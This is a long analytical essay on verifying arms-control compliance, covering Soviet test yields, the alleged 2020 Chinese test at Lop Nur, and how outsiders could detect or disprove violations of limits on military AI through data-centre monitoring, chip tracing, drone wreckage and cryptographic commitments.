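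Bayes' rule shows that some of the evidence was weak. Suppose the correction is perfect and 95 per cent of estimates fall within a factor of two of the true yield. If Soviet engineers test at exactly 150 kilotons, half of the estimates will exceed the limit by chance. If they test at 300, nearly all will. An estimate above 150 is therefore only about twice as likely from a test at 300 as from a legal test at 150, a likelihood ratio of about 2. With the uncorrected Nevada formula, nearly every legal test at 150 would also appear to break the limit, so the ratio falls to about 1 and the estimate provides almost no evidence of a violation. Repeating the estimate for a hundred tests would not help, because they would all contain the same error.

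The treaty's drafters had foreseen the problem and required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of some past tests, but only after ratification. The United States could not measure yields well, partly because it lacked this data, and senators were therefore reluctant to ratify the treaty. The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, since bomb designers cannot predict a yield exactly. Even an accurately measured small excess was therefore doubtful evidence of a violation.

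The two countries addressed the problem with a joint experiment. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk. The American team ran a cable down a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and an instrument recorded how quickly the cable shortened. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the scientists could work out the yield without relying on waves that had crossed a continent. Seismic stations recorded the same explosions, so scientists on both sides could check the seismic estimates against the cable measurements. For the Soviet test, Sykes and Göran Ekström reported in 1989 that the two methods agreed closely, at about 115 kilotons.

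The explosion supported the larger correction, though one test could not prove that every earlier test had been legal. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had already concluded in 1988 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit, so the accusation was probably wrong. In 1990 the two presidents signed rules that allowed measurements at the site of large tests, and the treaty took effect that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

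### The suspected Chinese test of 2020

In February 2026 American officials accused China of a nuclear test far smaller than the Soviet ones, which made the seismic evidence much harder to interpret. The rule was also stricter, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. The treaty is not in force, because nine of the states whose ratification it requires, including China and the United States, have not ratified it. All 187 signatories must still respect its purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups. China has also had a declared moratorium on testing since July 1996.

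Experts disagree about what counts as a nuclear explosion. Liang writes that the negotiators all understood the ban to cover any self-sustaining, "supercritical" chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, argue that the treaty has no agreed definition of an explosion and that the line is hard to draw in practice. Laboratories in several countries run experiments just below that line.

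DiNanno told the Geneva conference on 6 February that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said Chinese forces had hidden it by "decoupling", which means setting off the bomb in a large cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. He also said China had been preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons, but he gave no evidence for either statement. His colleague Christopher Yeaw gave some evidence eleven days later, in a talk recorded in the Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw* (2026). A station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had detected a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Greenwich time. Yeaw said the signal did not match an earthquake or the rippling blasts of a mine, and that there was "very little possibility" it was anything but a single explosion.

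The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the treaty's monitoring stations, had replied to DiNanno on the day he spoke. The CTBTO (2026) reported no event consistent with a nuclear test and said its network can identify tests of about 500 tonnes or more. On 17 February, the day of Yeaw's talk, it added that its stations had recorded two very small events at 9:18, twelve seconds apart. Both were far below 500 tonnes, and its head, Robert Floyd, could not assess their cause with confidence "with this data alone". Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organisation mentioned the events only then. The most likely reason is that it now had an exact minute to check. The two statements are compatible because a real signal can be too weak to identify.

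NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found the signal. The signal's compressional waves, which push and pull the rock, were strong compared with its shear waves, which move the rock from side to side. Explosions often produce that pattern because they push outwards in every direction. But small earthquakes can show it too, especially when only one station has a good recording, and NORSAR had a good recording only from Makanchi. Liang reports that NORSAR said it "cannot confirm or refute" the accusation.

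The region also has many small seismic events with innocent causes. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of the network's data for signals too weak for the usual methods and found 30, including 12 on the day of the alleged test. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggests they came from mines and industrial sites that work by day. The alleged test falls within those hours. Kitov knew only its date and did not examine the 9:18 signal, so he can't say what caused it. But he shows that an analyst looking for a small event in the region that day would have had several to choose from.

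The location is uncertain too. Yeaw placed the event "right near" the Lop Nur test site, while Osugi puts the organisation's coordinates well over 100 kilometres away. Rombach (2026) makes the fullest case for taking the accusation seriously in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*. He describes both signals as explosions beneath the site, which goes further than Floyd did, but also suggests that the second came from the cavity collapsing after the blast. A collapse would happen where the blast did, yet the organisation's two coordinates are about 60 kilometres apart. One station cannot fix a position well, so the distance does not rule out a collapse, but the published data do not support one either.

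The table compares the main observations with three possible causes.

| Observation | Hidden nuclear test | Single chemical blast | Small earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong compressional waves | Expected | Expected | Possible |
| Two signals, 12 seconds apart | Possible, if a cavity collapsed | Possible, with a second event | Possible |
| No announced detection of radioactive gas | Possible, if the rock held it in | Expected | Expected |
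| No visible change in satellite images of one tunnel area | Possible | Expected | Expected |

Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnels at Lop Nur taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020. China could have tested elsewhere on the site, or without leaving a trace on the surface. None of the four observations is much more probable under one cause than under the others, so the likelihood ratios are all fairly close to 1.

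Comparing an event's waveforms with those of past events can sometimes settle such a question. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that the waves from a magnitude 4.8 event near Lop Nur looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of old nuclear tests. The waves from the 2020 event were roughly a hundred times smaller.

The event's size is also weaker evidence of a nuclear test than it seems. According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated the yield at 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which found that a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, and one in salt by up to 70. A test hidden in rock could therefore have been 60 to 600 tonnes. Rombach applies the same reasoning to an American estimate of 10 tonnes, gets 200 to 400, and argues that so large a blast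 was probably nuclear. But that yield assumes China hid the blast in a cavity. Otherwise it was about 10 tonnes, which a truckload of ordinary explosives could produce. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst quoted in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), thinks a chemical explosion of a few tons could have caused the shaking.

Even if Yeaw is right that the event was an explosion, it may not have been nuclear, because analysts cannot tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same strength by seismic waves alone. They would need other evidence, such as radioactive gas collected by aircraft, intercepted conversations or photographs of equipment. Science reports that American officials have not said whether they have any of these for 2020. Yeaw mentioned "additional data" but did not release it, and the officials may well have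 a good source to protect. On the public evidence alone, a likelihood ratio of about 2 seems generous. It would raise a trusting analyst's estimated probability of a nuclear test from 10 to 18 per cent, and a suspicious analyst's from 50 to 67.

There was already some reason to suspect China. It has carried out only 45 acknowledged nuclear tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, and it is expanding its arsenal, so its engineers have more to learn from new tests. Even if the chain reaction became supercritical, that may have been an accident. Rodgers and Bermudez point out that an American safety test in 1957 unexpectedly produced a yield of 500 tons. Rombach considers 200 to 400 tonnes too much for a safety test, but a safety test that went wrong could produce that much.

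China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for new American tests. An essay in China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) maintains that China has kept its moratorium for thirty years. A denial provides almost no evidence, because a guilty government would issue one as readily as an innocent one. Seismic data would be much more informative. China's earthquake agency runs a large network of seismometers that is mostly closed to foreigners, and the Columbia geophysicist Paul Richards told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have relevant recordings. A refusal to share them would count only slightly against China, since the same recordings might expose legal military work.

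The timing gives some support to the complaint about a pretext. Trump ordered American nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries in October 2025, three months before his officials described the 2020 event. American law also allows new tests if another state conducts one, according to Rombach, so a finding against China would be legally useful. But the State Department had already raised concerns about Lop Nur in 2019, so officials did not invent the suspicion to justify testing.

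How strong the evidence must be depends on the response. Yeaw argues that the United States suffers an "intolerable disadvantage" if its rivals test in secret while it holds back, which amounts to a very high L. Rombach, and Rodgers and Bermudez, reply that a return to testing would help China and Russia more than the United States, which already has the most data. If they are right, new American tests would be harmful if China were innocent and would recover little if it were guilty, so they would require very strong evidence. Asking China for its seismic records requires hardly any evidence.

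The United States has since tried to improve its evidence. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in a tunnel in Nevada to learn how to detect a decoupled explosion. According to the Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026), a Reuters report, the data will help test the models the United States uses to detect nuclear explosions. The experiment resembles the one of 1988, but it had no Chinese participants and took place in Nevada's rock, which analysts already knew very well when they misjudged Soviet yields.

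The United States and China have also taken quieter steps. In late September the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), reported private talks on China's arsenal amid doubts about its compliance. On 6 October CNN reported that the two sides had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea China had raised first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing Western reports, said that American officials were also open to visits to test sites, but that Trump and Xi had not discussed the matter when they met in September. China's proposal is a change, since it had earlier declined the Biden administration's invitation to the Nevada site.

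A tour of a laboratory would reveal almost nothing about a tunnel at Lop Nur, but inspectors at the test site could find a hidden cavity by measuring gravity and electrical resistance at the surface. The treaty provides for such inspections, but only once it has been ratified and is in force. They would be the best way to settle the dispute, but the dispute makes ratification less likely, as was also true of the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit.

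### Five questions for any accusation

A reader without access to secret files can still ask five questions about a compliance claim.

1. What exactly does the rule forbid, and did the accused state accept it? The answer should be a sentence from an agreed text, which the Shenzhen understanding lacks.
2. What did somebody observe, such as a magnitude, a photograph or a document? Officials should be able to give each step from there to "a secret test".
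3. What innocent explanations are there, and how often would they produce the same observation? They include accidents, missed deadlines and a different reading of the rule. An accuser who has not looked for innocent cases cannot know the likelihood ratio.
4. Who can repeat the analysis? A seismologist with separate data is a real check. An allied government that has read the accuser's file and agrees with it is a weaker one, as it may share the accuser's errors.
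5. What is the accuser withholding, and why? Protecting a source can justify hiding how officials learned something. It seldom justifies hiding the date, the place or the rule. Yeaw gave the minute and the station, and NORSAR published its own analysis two days later, whereas outsiders waited more than three years just for the name of the 9M729.

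## What could outsiders see of a violation involving military AI?

The dispute over the suspected Chinese nuclear test at least began with a signal that seismologists in several countries could examine. If a state broke a limit on military AI, the visible evidence might be a large building or a wrecked drone, or there might be none, depending on what the limit covered. Governments could limit the computing power used to train a model, what the finished model can do, or its use in a particular weapon or command system. They could also specify the part a person must play in a decision.

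National technical means, such as satellites and radio receivers, are most useful for monitoring a limit on training and least useful for monitoring a rule about people. But no two governments have accepted a limit on training, and the Lima and Shenzhen statements are rules about people.

### Computing power for training

Engineers train a large model by running thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months, usually in one data centre. Researchers measure a site's computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 and its share of the server use about a kilowatt, and cooling adds more. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that 20,000 H100s could carry out 10²⁷ operations in two years if they ran almost constantly. They would draw about 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 American homes.

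Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which the owner has to remove. The research group Epoch AI finds large sites mainly by their cooling equipment, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. It estimates a site's capacity by comparing satellite images with building permits and hardware specifications. The power supply is another sign, though it isn't always beside the data centre. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines in Mississippi for its Colossus 2 data centre, which is across the state line in Memphis.

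Satellite images taken over months show a data center's foundations, roofs and chillers appearing in order, and thermal images can show when the cooling starts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of sites in Memphis and Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the companies' announcements. It finds enough inconsistencies to advise against relying on official timelines and permits alone.

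Satellite images can't show what a data centre's chips are computing. A data centre training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Heavy power use day and night doesn't prove that a site is used for AI either, because cryptocurrency miners use power the same way, and the United States alone has at least 137 mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. A satellite image can establish that a state has an undeclared site, which would itself be a violation if the agreement required states to declare every large one. If the agreement only capped training, the image would be a reason to ask questions but wouldn't prove a violation.

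Purchase records also help, because very few companies make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's figures to show that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to the company that owns them. But knowing who owns the chips doesn't always reveal where they are. Epoch AI had confirmed the location of sites holding only about 15 per cent of the chips, although it was looking only for the largest sites.

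The records are worst for illegal chip transfers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000 of them, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Investigators who work from individual shipments find much less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation, identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, which would be about 450 chips at around $30,000 each.

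Plans to buy chips are weaker evidence than shipments. Chinese companies planned 39 data centres with 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, but people familiar with American investigations doubted that any smuggling network could supply so many, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Treating the plans as proof that the companies had the chips would repeat the Admiralty's mistake of 1909, when it assumed that ships ordered early would be finished early.

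### How large could a hidden data centre be?

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can find most data centres above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, if the owner isn't trying to hide them. At that size, the cooling equipment looks out of place on such a small building. At a tenth of the size, it resembles the rooftop equipment on hospitals and hotels. The figure comes from a single study, in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

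Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that a government deliberately conceals, though the upper end would be difficult to hide. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million of the world's chips to remain unaccounted for after further tracing, which sets a looser limit on the size of any hidden site. They stress that the range for concealed sites is very uncertain, partly because intelligence agencies don't publish what they can detect.

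The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. In a passage that a reader quotes beneath the group's post on the scenario, it estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be 20,000 to 280,000 of today's chips, perhaps spread over many sites. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and that both sides carry out their plans competently. It also assumes access that outsiders don't have now. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the two countries in the scenario trace existing chips through the manufacturers' customer records and let each other's auditors into factories and data centres. Without that access, a government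 would probably miss more of the diverted computing power.

Electricity records could reveal far smaller sites. Parshall finds that even 16 chips with their own electricity meter would almost always stand out, because they use as much power as 20 households and run constantly. Power companies already do similar work. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings from different points on its network to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the thefts by more than 80 per cent. But BC Hydro owned the network, while a foreign government would need the accused state's records, so this method is of little use to an accuser working alone.

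These estimates matter only in relation to the limit that states choose. The proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare would forbid training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. By Parshall's arithmetic, 20,000 chips could reach the highest limit in two years, and outsiders would have a fair chance of finding them, but 20 chips could reach the lowest. That limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which relies on extensive inspection to enforce it.

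Better training methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Parshall puts the current improvement at threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 20,000 chips to train today would take about 2,200 in two years. The site would draw under 4 megawatts, well below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

Much military AI does not need a large data centre. Software that recognises a radar in a drone's camera footage is tiny compared with a leading general-purpose model, and it runs on a computer that fits in one hand. A cap on large-scale training would not cover it, and a search for large data centres would not find its developers.

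### What a model can do

A limit on capability might forbid a model that can break into a command network by itself. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download the model and test it. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have published many of their best models this way, and the Chinese armed forces have asked suppliers for systems that use DeepSeek's models. But outsiders can't test whatever a military contractor has added to the published model.

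Outsiders would have to infer what a secret model can do from its effects. An attack that used dozens of previously unknown software flaws within an hour would suggest a very capable AI system, but it could also be the work of a large team that had collected the flaws for years. Computing power is also a poor guide to capability, because training methods improve quickly and a state can copy or steal a capable model that somebody else trained. A successful attack would be the most convincing sign of a forbidden capability, but it would come too late to prevent the damage.

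### Reading an army's shopping list

A limit on deployment would keep AI out of a particular weapon or command system. Armies often have to tell suppliers what they want before they can deploy anything, so their purchasing notices give outsiders an early look. The most detailed public study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, CSET, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese armed forces published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used a language model to help select the documents and to translate them, then read many themselves and checked the ones they used against the Chinese text.

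Some of the requests were specific. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to recognise camouflaged people, pick out submarines from sonar recordings and assess the damage after a strike. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The researchers found no request for a major weapons system.

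The researchers caution that a request doesn't show whether anyone delivered a working product or whether the armed forces adopted it. In some requests about space, the Chinese word for "target" may only mean an object for the software to detect, so a programme to track satellites can look in translation like one to attack them. The study also largely leaves out robots and autonomous vehicles, which the researchers plan to cover later, so it is of limited use for understanding drone swarms. The documents are no longer online and the researchers withhold citations to them, so other analysts would have to ask CSET for the evidence to check it.

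A contract award is better evidence than a request because it shows that the army chose a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that 1,560 organisations had won the 2,857 awards in its data, but only 338 had won more than one. This looks like widespread experimenting. Even an award doesn't show how soldiers will use the product. A notice for target-recognition software would read the same whether or not an officer was going to approve each target.

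Purchasing notices would be even less useful for nuclear command. A ministry could buy software to sort warning data, train officers in simulations or recommend a launch, and describe all of it as "decision support". It would probably not advertise the most sensitive software.

### Exercises, wreckage and video

Outsiders can use satellites, ships and aircraft to watch a swarm take off, divide and attack during an exercise, and receivers to record its radio traffic. If the drones keep attacking after their radio links fall silent, they may be choosing their own targets, or they may be flying to coordinates that an officer entered beforehand. In Ukraine, both armies also fly drones that emit no radio signal because a pilot steers them the whole way through a trailing fibre-optic cable.

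A captured weapon is much better evidence of what a system can do. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone with an Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made circuit board. The service said the drone could search for and select targets by itself. The processor shows that the drone could run demanding image-recognition software. To learn what the software did, examiners would have to recover it from the drone's memory, which may be encrypted or burnt. They would also have to show that nobody had altered it since the capture, because the people holding the wreck are usually at war with the people they accuse. Laboratories in several countries could each examine a copy, a precaution that would have exposed the problems with the yellow rain results much sooner.

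Battlefield videos are plentiful and easy to misread. Many show a box locked onto a vehicle as the drone dives. In some cases the software chose the vehicle, while in others the pilot chose it and the software only steered for the last few hundred metres, when jamming often cuts the link. Both cases could look identical on video. Armies also choose which videos to post, so the videos are a poor guide to how often either happens.

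The best-known public allegation of an autonomous attack came from a United Nations panel of experts on Libya. In 2021 the panel reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made attack drone, against retreating troops the year before. It wrote that the weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Its evidence included photographs of wreckage. Newspapers reported that a robot might have hunted down people on its own for the first time, but the panel had not said that the drones were in autonomous mode during any particular attack, or that they had killed anyone in that mode. The head of the company that makes the Kargu-2 said an operator had to press a button before it could attack. The public evidence still doesn't settle whether the drones attacked autonomously, and no rule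 agreed between states forbade the attack in either case.

### The same drone, with and without a person

The same drone may be able to attack targets on its own or wait for an operator's approval. In both modes, a program searches the camera images for objects that resemble the targets it has been trained to recognise. In the supervised mode, the drone sends a picture to an operator and circles until the operator answers. In the automatic mode, it attacks once the program's confidence in the match passes a set level, such as 90 per cent. The difference may be one software setting, and the airframe, engine, explosive and crater are the same in both modes.

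Two accidents in the 2003 Iraq war show that an outside observer may be unable to tell whether a person decided to fire a weapon. On 23 March an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both of its crew. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Both systems had mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the first battery's crew decided to fire at the Tornado, but the second battery was in automatic mode and fired once its launchers were ready. An observer on the ground would have seen a missile rise and an aircraft fall both times. Investigators could tell the difference because they could question the crews and examine the equipment, but a foreign accuser could do neither.

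Outsiders can learn a little more from the timing of an attack. If a drone attacks a truck half a second after first sighting it, nobody had time to approve that truck on a screen. But an officer may have approved the area and the type of vehicle an hour earlier, so the timing doesn't rule out all human involvement.

Harack and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort, but that detailed rules for mobile devices in areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles.

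### Insiders and intercepted messages

Insiders such as programmers and drone operators can report what cameras can't record, and they are useful when physical signs are faint. Baker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a government that spread its forbidden computing across many small sites would probably need many accomplices, any of whom might reveal it.

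An intercepted message can prove that a person fired a weapon. In September 1983, American diplomats played recordings at the UN Security Council in which a Soviet pilot reported shooting down a Korean airliner. The Soviet government had at first denied it, then admitted it. An autonomous weapon has no pilot to overhear, so anyone claiming that it fired without human approval would have to rely on the lack of an intercepted order. That is weak evidence, because officers could approve every shot over a buried cable without anyone abroad hearing it.

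The American case against Iraq in 2003 shows how badly informants and intercepts can mislead. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. Much of the evidence came from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, whose account American analysts knew mainly through German reports. In 2011 the engineer admitted that he had made it up. Powell also quoted an intercept in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from wireless instructions. Analysts heard the words correctly but took them as a sign of concealment. *Saddam's Delusions* (Woods, Lacey and Murray, 2006), a study of captured Iraqi records for the American military, concluded that the order had been part of an attempt to comply with UN resolutions.

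Officials have good reasons to keep such evidence secret. The recordings from 1983 came from a Japanese listening post, and playing them revealed what the post could hear. If only eight people knew that a swarm had been in automatic mode, publishing it would leave the rival's security service with only eight people to investigate. Removing the identifying details protects the source but also removes what outsiders would need to check the story.

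### Signs and innocent explanations

The last column of the table gives a judgement of how far each sign would support a charge, assuming the observation is accurate.

| Restriction | Observable sign | Innocent explanation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power for training | Large undeclared site with heavy cooling and power lines | Cryptocurrency mining, or running models for customers | Strong that the site exists; weak on what it trains |
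| Cap on computing power for training | More chips bought than known sites contain | Resale, storage, or private owners nobody has traced | Moderate |
| Limit on a model's capability | Cyberattack beyond anything known models can do | A large team with a stock of unknown flaws | Weak to moderate |
| Ban on AI in a given weapon | Purchasing notice for the forbidden function | An experiment that failed, or an ambiguous word | Weak |
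| Ban on AI in a given weapon | Forbidden software in captured weapons | Tampering after capture, or changes by one unit | Strong if separate laboratories agree |
| Ban on AI in nuclear command | Officials describe plans to use it | Use in training or in sorting warning data | Weak |
| Human involvement | Drones keep attacking without a radio link | Targets approved before launch, or a cable | Weak |
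| Human involvement | Insider's account or intercepted order | Invention, or a misunderstood phrase | Moderate alone; strong if independent sources agree |

### A charge against a swarm

Suppose 96 drones destroy a line of coastal radars in four minutes, and American officials accuse China of breaching the Shenzhen understanding by letting the swarm choose its own targets.

The accusers could start with what Chinese engineers have said in public. CETC, a state defence company, claims that one person can control a swarm of 96 drones. In a state television video from 2026, its engineers said that the drones could "operate entirely on their own without human controls", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* notes that researchers linked to the armed forces have also studied lethal autonomous swarms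 for fighting in cities. This evidence makes it credible that China has such a swarm, but it reveals little about the attack, because the engineers would have made the same boast whether or not an officer later approved the targets. The request for a system to control more than 80 aircraft is also ambiguous, since an army that wanted to take people out of the decision would have less need for central control.

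Video of the attack would add some evidence. If it showed 96 separate strikes in four minutes, a single operator would have had two and a half seconds for each drone, too little to examine a picture and think about it. American officials could reasonably say that no one person had judged every target during the attack. Chinese officials could reply that ten operators had shared the work, or that a commander had approved a list of radars the day before. Coastal radars don't move much, so a list would be an ordinary way to plan the strike. The charge would be stronger if the drones had hit mobile launchers that arrived after the drones took off, because nobody could have listed their positions in advance.

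Wreckage could also help show whether an operator had approved each target. If laboratories in three countries recovered the same software from several drones, with records showing that it had picked new targets after launch without waiting for an operator's answer, the accusers would have strong evidence that no operator approved those targets individually. Someone from the command post could then explain whether the commander had set the drones to operate this way or a fault had caused it.

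Even this evidence would not prove a violation under the weakest of Bessent's three descriptions, because someone ordered the launch. With only the television claims, the purchasing notices and the video, American officials could fairly say that China had used a swarm able to choose its own targets, but not that the swarm had actually chosen them.

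## Can a state show that it complies without revealing its secrets?

If the accusation over the swarm attack were false, Chinese officials could defend themselves by producing the file in which a commander approved each radar as a target the day before. But the file might also show which satellites had found the radars and how many drones the army assigns to each one, so they would have good reason to keep it secret. An innocent state in this position needs to prove one fact in a file without revealing the rest.

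Nearly all research on how a state could show that it complies with limits on AI without revealing its secrets concerns large data centres. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that AI chips keep records of the models they train. Akash Wasil and colleagues listed ten methods in *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024) and sorted them by how much help they need from the suspected state. Satellites and customs records need none, inspections need its permission, and reports from chips need rules about how companies build the chips. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals, seven of which would send inspectors to data centres.

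### Counting chips

In the simplest arrangement, each state declares where its AI data centres are and how many chips each one holds. Inspectors visit, check that a random sample of the chips is there, and install cameras to show whether anyone moves the chips. The inspectors learn the building's layout and computing power, but nothing about the models inside.

Checking a small sample can be enough to detect missing chips. Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips in one hall but has moved 500 elsewhere. About 60 random checks would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing. If the state had moved only 100, they would need about 300 checks.

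Counting chips can't show what they are computing. An inspector at a nuclear plant can wipe a surface and test the cloth for uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from forbidden work.

Inspectors can also count chips only at sites they know about. Baker and colleagues assume that a set of checks is roughly as strong as its weakest part, since a cheating state will pick the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false reports about known sites but only 30 per cent of hidden sites, a cheating state would build a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten found that existing proposals concentrate on known sites.

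Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other states removed and destroyed. Investigators from the body that oversees the treaty later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on a town in March 2017.

### Managed access

The same convention has the most developed rules for managed access, which is inspection that lets the host shield secrets unrelated to the question being checked. A member state that suspects another can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on its territory, including a military base. The host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside the site. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may also limit the inspectors to a few buildings that they pick at random. If it keeps a room closed, it must make every reasonable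 effort to answer the inspectors' question in some other way.

The host can also limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed chemical is present. The inspectors' instruments can compare a sample with a library of listed chemicals and hide everything else. The inspectors then get something close to a yes or no, without learning a company's secret formula.

Inspectors have used managed access in routine visits to chemical plants and in practice exercises. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapon that member states had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. But in the convention's first 25 years, no state demanded a real challenge inspection. A government that demanded one and found nothing would look foolish, and its rival might demand one in return. So no one has tested managed access at a suspicious military base, the case most like a dispute over military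 AI.

Under New START, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases, where they could choose a missile and count its warheads while covers hid the warheads' exact shape.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is a test that inspectors can run on a model without being able to copy it. Baker and colleagues describe a small computing cluster for this purpose. The inspecting state supplies and runs the machines, so it knows the test is genuine. The host controls the building and whatever leaves it, so it knows that only a short result, such as "pass", comes out. No rival states are known to have built such a cluster. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted a simpler method with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using chip features meant to stop each party from seeing the other's data. With either method, the host could submit a compliant model for testing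 and use a different one in the field.

### Records kept by chips

Shavit's method is meant to close that gap in data centres. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights of the model it was working on. The developer would keep records of each training run. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which declared run each fingerprint came from. The inspectors would then repeat random pieces of those runs on a computer both sides trusted and check that the weights came out nearly the same. They would learn that the chips had been used as declared, without taking the model away.

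The suspected state has the chips in its own buildings and can spend years attacking them. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips would withstand such attacks. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component made by Intel. In 2024 alone, Intel counted 55 flaws in related technologies made by itself and its competitor AMD. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

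Engineers could instead attach separate devices to existing chips to sample the data passing between them or measure their power use. Both sides could examine these devices before installing them, but a chip's activity would have to be inferred from external measurements, which leaves a margin of error. A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or FlexHEG, puts a small security processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, where it could block forbidden work.

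The margin of error matters more when the limit on training is low. A site with 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the sensors can account for computing use only to within 5 per cent, the owner could hide 360,000 chip-hours a month. At the speed Parshall assumed in the 20,000-chip example, that is about 10²⁴ operations, so the owner could reach the lowest proposed limit in one month. Reaching the highest, 10²⁷, would take about 80 years.

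### Proving a fact without opening the file

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope whose contents the owner can't change. Suppose an officer approves a target at 14:02:07. The army's computer writes "approved, 14:02:07", adds a long random number, and puts both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing one character gives a completely different code, and a sound hash function makes it impractical to find another text with the same code. The army gives the code to a rival or a neutral body that evening. If a dispute arises, the army reveals the text and the random number, and anyone can recompute the code and check whether it matches.

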